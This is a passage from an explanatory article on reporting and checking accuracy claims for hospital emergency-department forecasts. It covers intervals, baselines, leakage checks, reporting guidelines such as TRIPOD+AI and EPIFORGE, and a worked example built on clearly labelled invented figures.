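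The direction of the errors matters too. In Madinah, Alenezi and colleagues found that ridge regression had the lowest MAE, but a neural network did best on a measure that penalized underestimates more heavily than overestimates. They say each hospital has to establish for itself whether any of their models is accurate enough for staffing.

The invented hospital's analysts could start with their own rostering rule. If the department plans one nurse for every 12 expected arrivals, they can convert both models' forecasts for the 84 days into numbers of nurses and compare these with the numbers the actual arrivals would have required. On many days both forecasts will give the same number of nurses, so any difference in accuracy won't affect staffing. On the remaining days, the analysts can count how often each model would have left the department short, and by how many nurses.

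## Writing up a result and checking a published one

The invented hospital's analysts wrote "MAE 10.8 (95% CI 10.6 to 11.0), 20% better than the baseline, best on every metric". A reader can't tell which baseline they used, when the test took place or what the interval measures. The missing information would fit in one paragraph and one table.

### What a report should contain

A report on a small hospital dataset should give at least:

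- the first and last dates of the training and test periods, and the number of days in each
- the number of forecast origins, and the number of roughly independent units in the test (weeks for daily arrivals, patients for forecasts about patients)
- every baseline, with the inputs, the refitting schedule and the number of settings tried for each model
- the primary error measure and horizon, and whether the analysts chose them before seeing any test errors
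- the number of training runs, and whether the analysts averaged the scores or the forecasts
- what each "±" or interval measures, and what the analysts repeated or resampled to get it
- the paired difference from the strongest baseline, in patients, with its interval
- the code, or at least a file of all the forecasts and actual counts

The file of forecasts is the most useful item, because a reader can recalculate every error, interval and test from it. The invented hospital's file would have 84 rows, one for each test day, with columns for the actual count, the two baselines and the ten training runs. Daily totals for a whole department are also much easier to share than patient records.

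### The invented result, written up

The analysts' results table could look like this. The test covers 84 days from early December to the end of February, with 12 weekly origins and forecasts one to seven days ahead. All intervals are 95%, calculated from the 12 weekly averages.

| Model (invented data) | MAE, patients a day (interval) | Standard deviation across ten runs | Network's gain, patients a day (interval) | Network's relative improvement |
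|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, average score of ten runs | 10.8 (9.6 to 12.0) | 0.3 | – | – |
| SARIMA | 11.1 (10.4 to 11.8) | No random choices | 0.3 (−1.0 to 1.6) | 2.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 13.5 (12.0 to 15.0) | No random choices | 2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) | 20% |

The last row needs two more invented figures, standard deviations of 2.4 for the seasonal naive forecast's weekly MAEs and 2.5 for the network's weekly gains over it.

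The headline claim could then read: "Over 12 winter weeks, the network's average error was 2.7 patients a day lower than the error from repeating last week's counts (95% interval 1.1 to 4.3), but the test was too short to show whether the network is more accurate than SARIMA (difference 0.3, interval −1.0 to 1.6)." The analysts can still mention the 20% improvement if they say it is relative to the seasonal naive forecast. They should drop "best on every metric" and the old interval of 10.6 to 11.0, which measured only the variation between training runs.

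### Checking a published claim

The quickest checks come first. The first three take a few minutes, and a reader who finds a 1% gain over the second-best model in a one-month test can skip the rest.

1. Work out the new model's gain over the best competing model. The warning sign is a headline that uses a weaker one. In the Florida study, the summary box by Huang and colleagues gives XGBoost's lead over the LSTM as the major finding, although the LSTM came last and SARIMA matched XGBoost. They do add in the same box that a simple statistical model forecasts as well as machine learning.
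2. Find the dates of the test period and count its weeks and winters. The warning sign is a split given only as a percentage, such as 80/20, or a test size given only in hours or rows.
3. Compare the error with the smallest one that is plausible. For Poisson arrivals, that is an MAE of about 0.8 times the square root of the average daily count. An MAE well below that suggests leakage. This check doesn't work for occupied beds, because most of tomorrow's patients are already in the hospital.
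4. Find out what the researchers repeated to get each "±" or interval. The warning sign is a missing number of runs or weeks. An interval of 2% to either side of the MAE from a three-month test almost certainly covers only training runs.
5. Check which inputs existed at the moment of the forecast. Warning signs are recorded weather among the inputs, scaling or decomposition of the full series, and an error that doesn't grow with the horizon.
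6. Look for a validation period, the number of settings tried for each model and the number of seeds. The warning sign is a methods section with only a training set and a test set, or a neural network with a single MAE and no mention of seeds.
7. Compare the wording of the conclusions with the tests. The warning sign is "outperforms" without a paired test, or against the result of one. In their discussion, Huang and colleagues credit XGBoost and LightGBM with "statistically validated but modest performance gains" compared with SARIMA. Their own test of XGBoost against SARIMA had a p-value of 0.94.

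Plots of forecasts against actual counts are weak evidence. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that offer such plots of a handful of series as proof. Even a forecast that repeats the last value produces a convincing plot, because its line is the actual line shifted by a day.

### Recalculating from a paper's own table

A reader can calculate the best model's gain over the second-best by subtracting one error from the other. Huang and colleagues used XGBoost as the reference for their tests partly because it had the lowest RMSE, at 12.63 patients a day. LightGBM had 12.68 and SARIMA 12.76, so XGBoost led LightGBM by 0.05 patients (0.4%) and SARIMA by 0.13 (1%), and both gaps are too small to change a staff roster.

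A reader can also estimate how wide an interval should be. If daily errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation of the absolute errors is about 0.76 times the MAE, so a 95% interval from *n* independent days extends about 148%/√n of the MAE to either side. The table gives the result for several test lengths, both for independent days and for absolute errors with a day-to-day correlation of 0.4.

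| Test days | Interval extends to either side, independent days | With a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28% | 43% |
| 84 | 16% | 25% |
| 180 | 11% | 17% |
| 365 | 8% | 12% |

The interval for the difference between two similar models is about as wide as these if their absolute errors have a correlation of 0.5, and a little under half as wide if the correlation is 0.9. A lead over the second-best model of less than half the figure in the table is therefore unlikely to be distinguishable from zero, unless the two models make almost the same errors. In the Mashhad study, the hybrid model led the simple regression by about 1% over 84 days, but it needed a lead of at least 7% to be distinguishable from zero.

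As with the Florida study, a reader can use the RMSE and MAE to estimate how many errors were treated as independent in calculating a published interval. Fattouh and colleagues tested forecasts of occupied beds in Freiburg at horizons of 30, 60, 90 and 180 days. Their lowest MAE was 38.8 beds (interval 36.2 to 41.5) and their highest was 43.1 (41.8 to 44.4). If the lowest and highest RMSEs (53.5 and 57.2) belong to the same two horizons, the intervals treat about 730 and 3,400 errors as independent. Two years of monthly forecast origins would produce close to those numbers of daily forecasts, with 24 × 30 = 720 for the shortest horizon and 19 × 180 = 3,420 for the longest.

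The intervals therefore very probably treat every forecast as independent, although most dates appear several times in the long-horizon forecasts. A reader could suspect this without any arithmetic, because both intervals come from the same test period but one is half as wide as the other. If the absolute errors had a correlation of 0.6 from one day to the next, the interval of 36 to 42 beds would widen to about 33 to 44.

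The smallest plausible error also helps when a paper compares its results with another hospital's. Huang and colleagues compare their LSTM's MAPE of 17.3% with the 4.87% that Ming and colleagues reported for an LSTM elsewhere, and suggest that dataset size may explain the gap. With about 85 Poisson arrivals a day, the lowest plausible MAPE for the Florida department is roughly 9%, so no model could have come close to 4.87% there.

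### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are checklists that expert panels agree on and journals often recommend or require. Three checklists are relevant to hospital forecasts. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether such a model was well built and fairly tested. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist for forecasts of infectious disease.

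| What a report should contain | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | EPIFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and size of the test data | Dates (item 5b) and a justification of the study size (item 10) | "Was there evidence that the sample size was reasonable?" | Time span of the validation, with a justification (item 10) |
| Baselines | Not required | Not covered | "Where possible, compare results to a benchmark" (item 12) |
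| Tuning | "any hyperparameter tuning" (item 12c) | Whether resampling repeated every development step | Number of models considered at each stage (item 10) |
| Repeated training runs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Interval for the measured error | Performance estimates "with confidence intervals" (item 23a) | Treated as imprecision, separate from bias | Only uncertainty in the forecasts themselves (item 14) |
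| Paired difference between models | Not covered | Not covered | Diebold–Mariano or permutation tests, as suggestions (item 12) |
| Data and code | Items 18e and 18f | Not covered | Items 6 and 9 |

The first two guidelines were written for predictions about individual patients, such as a person's risk of a heart attack, so parts of them do not fit a hospital's daily totals. Collins and colleagues ask for the number of participants with and without the outcome, and for any steps taken to blind the people who assess it, but neither has a clear meaning for a count of arrivals. For item 21, the number of participants in each analysis, the invented hospital's analysts could report the 12,600 patients who arrived during the test period. That would make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because the useful number is 12 weeks. Moons and colleagues give calibration, discrimination and net benefit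 as examples of suitable performance measures, but discrimination (how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who do not) doesn't apply to a daily total.

Other parts transfer well. PROBAST+AI includes questions about leakage and about whether the inputs were available when the model was meant to be used. The second question would catch a model that relies on recorded weather. TRIPOD+AI's separate checklist for abstracts also includes confidence intervals. Hospital papers could adopt that item unchanged, provided the interval reflects the test weeks.

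EPIFORGE is the reporting guideline that best fits hospital series, although it was designed for epidemics. Pollett and colleagues ask researchers to justify the forecast horizon and to state whether they made the forecasts in real time or retrospectively. If an earlier model has significantly beaten simpler ones on the same kind of target, they ask researchers to compare against it where possible, which would rule out many weak baselines. They also recommend publishing the forecasts with a time stamp (item 16), so that readers can verify that forecasts described as prospective were made in advance.

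A paper can follow a reporting checklist and still get its numbers wrong. Huang and colleagues cite TRIPOD+AI and report an interval for every model's MAE, as item 23a requires, but their intervals almost certainly treat every day as independent. Collins and colleagues, who wrote the checklist, state that it is not a tool for judging quality. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in the measured performance, from imprecision, which comes from a small test sample. A 12-week test can therefore be free of bias and still give an interval too wide to rank two models.

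### How often papers report intervals and tests

The best count of how often papers test their claims of improvement comes from medical imaging. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. The papers covered image classification and segmentation, which means outlining structures such as organs and tumours. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

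More than half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. When papers reported a standard deviation, it usually came from cross-validation folds, different training configurations or an unclear method. Only five segmentation papers and no classification papers reported one for an independent test set.

Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first, or better. For segmentation, with *d* for the first method's lead, *n* for the number of test cases, *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the standard deviations of the two methods' scores and *r* for the correlation between them, it is

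probability = T( −d√n / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂) )

where T is the cumulative *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula assumes independent cases and no prior reason to favour either method. For the invented network and SARIMA over 12 weeks, it gives about 30%.

Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers gave enough detail for this calculation. The probability that a claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. A claim with a 10% chance of being wrong is probably right, so these percentages are not the shares of claims that were false. Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate the correlations, and often the standard deviations, from other data, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with higher and lower values.

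In these papers, the median gap between the top two methods was 0.01 on scales from 0 to 1, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Supporting a lead of 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images for classification and about ten times as many for segmentation. Few hospital forecasting test sets contain even 62 separate weeks.

No comparable count seems to exist for hospital forecasting. Sas and colleagues write that formal comparisons of accuracy are still fairly uncommon in emergency department research, and that many papers draw conclusions from the errors alone, but they give no figure.

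The review *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* included 19 studies that forecast case numbers or similar totals for whole populations. Only three reported an explicit test on a later period not used to fit the model. Without such a test, a confidence interval or p-value is weak evidence of future accuracy.

In *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues have updated a scoring system for how completely papers follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist, so counts of what papers report may become more common. But a forecasting paper could get full marks without reporting repeated training runs or paired differences, because the checklist has no item for either.
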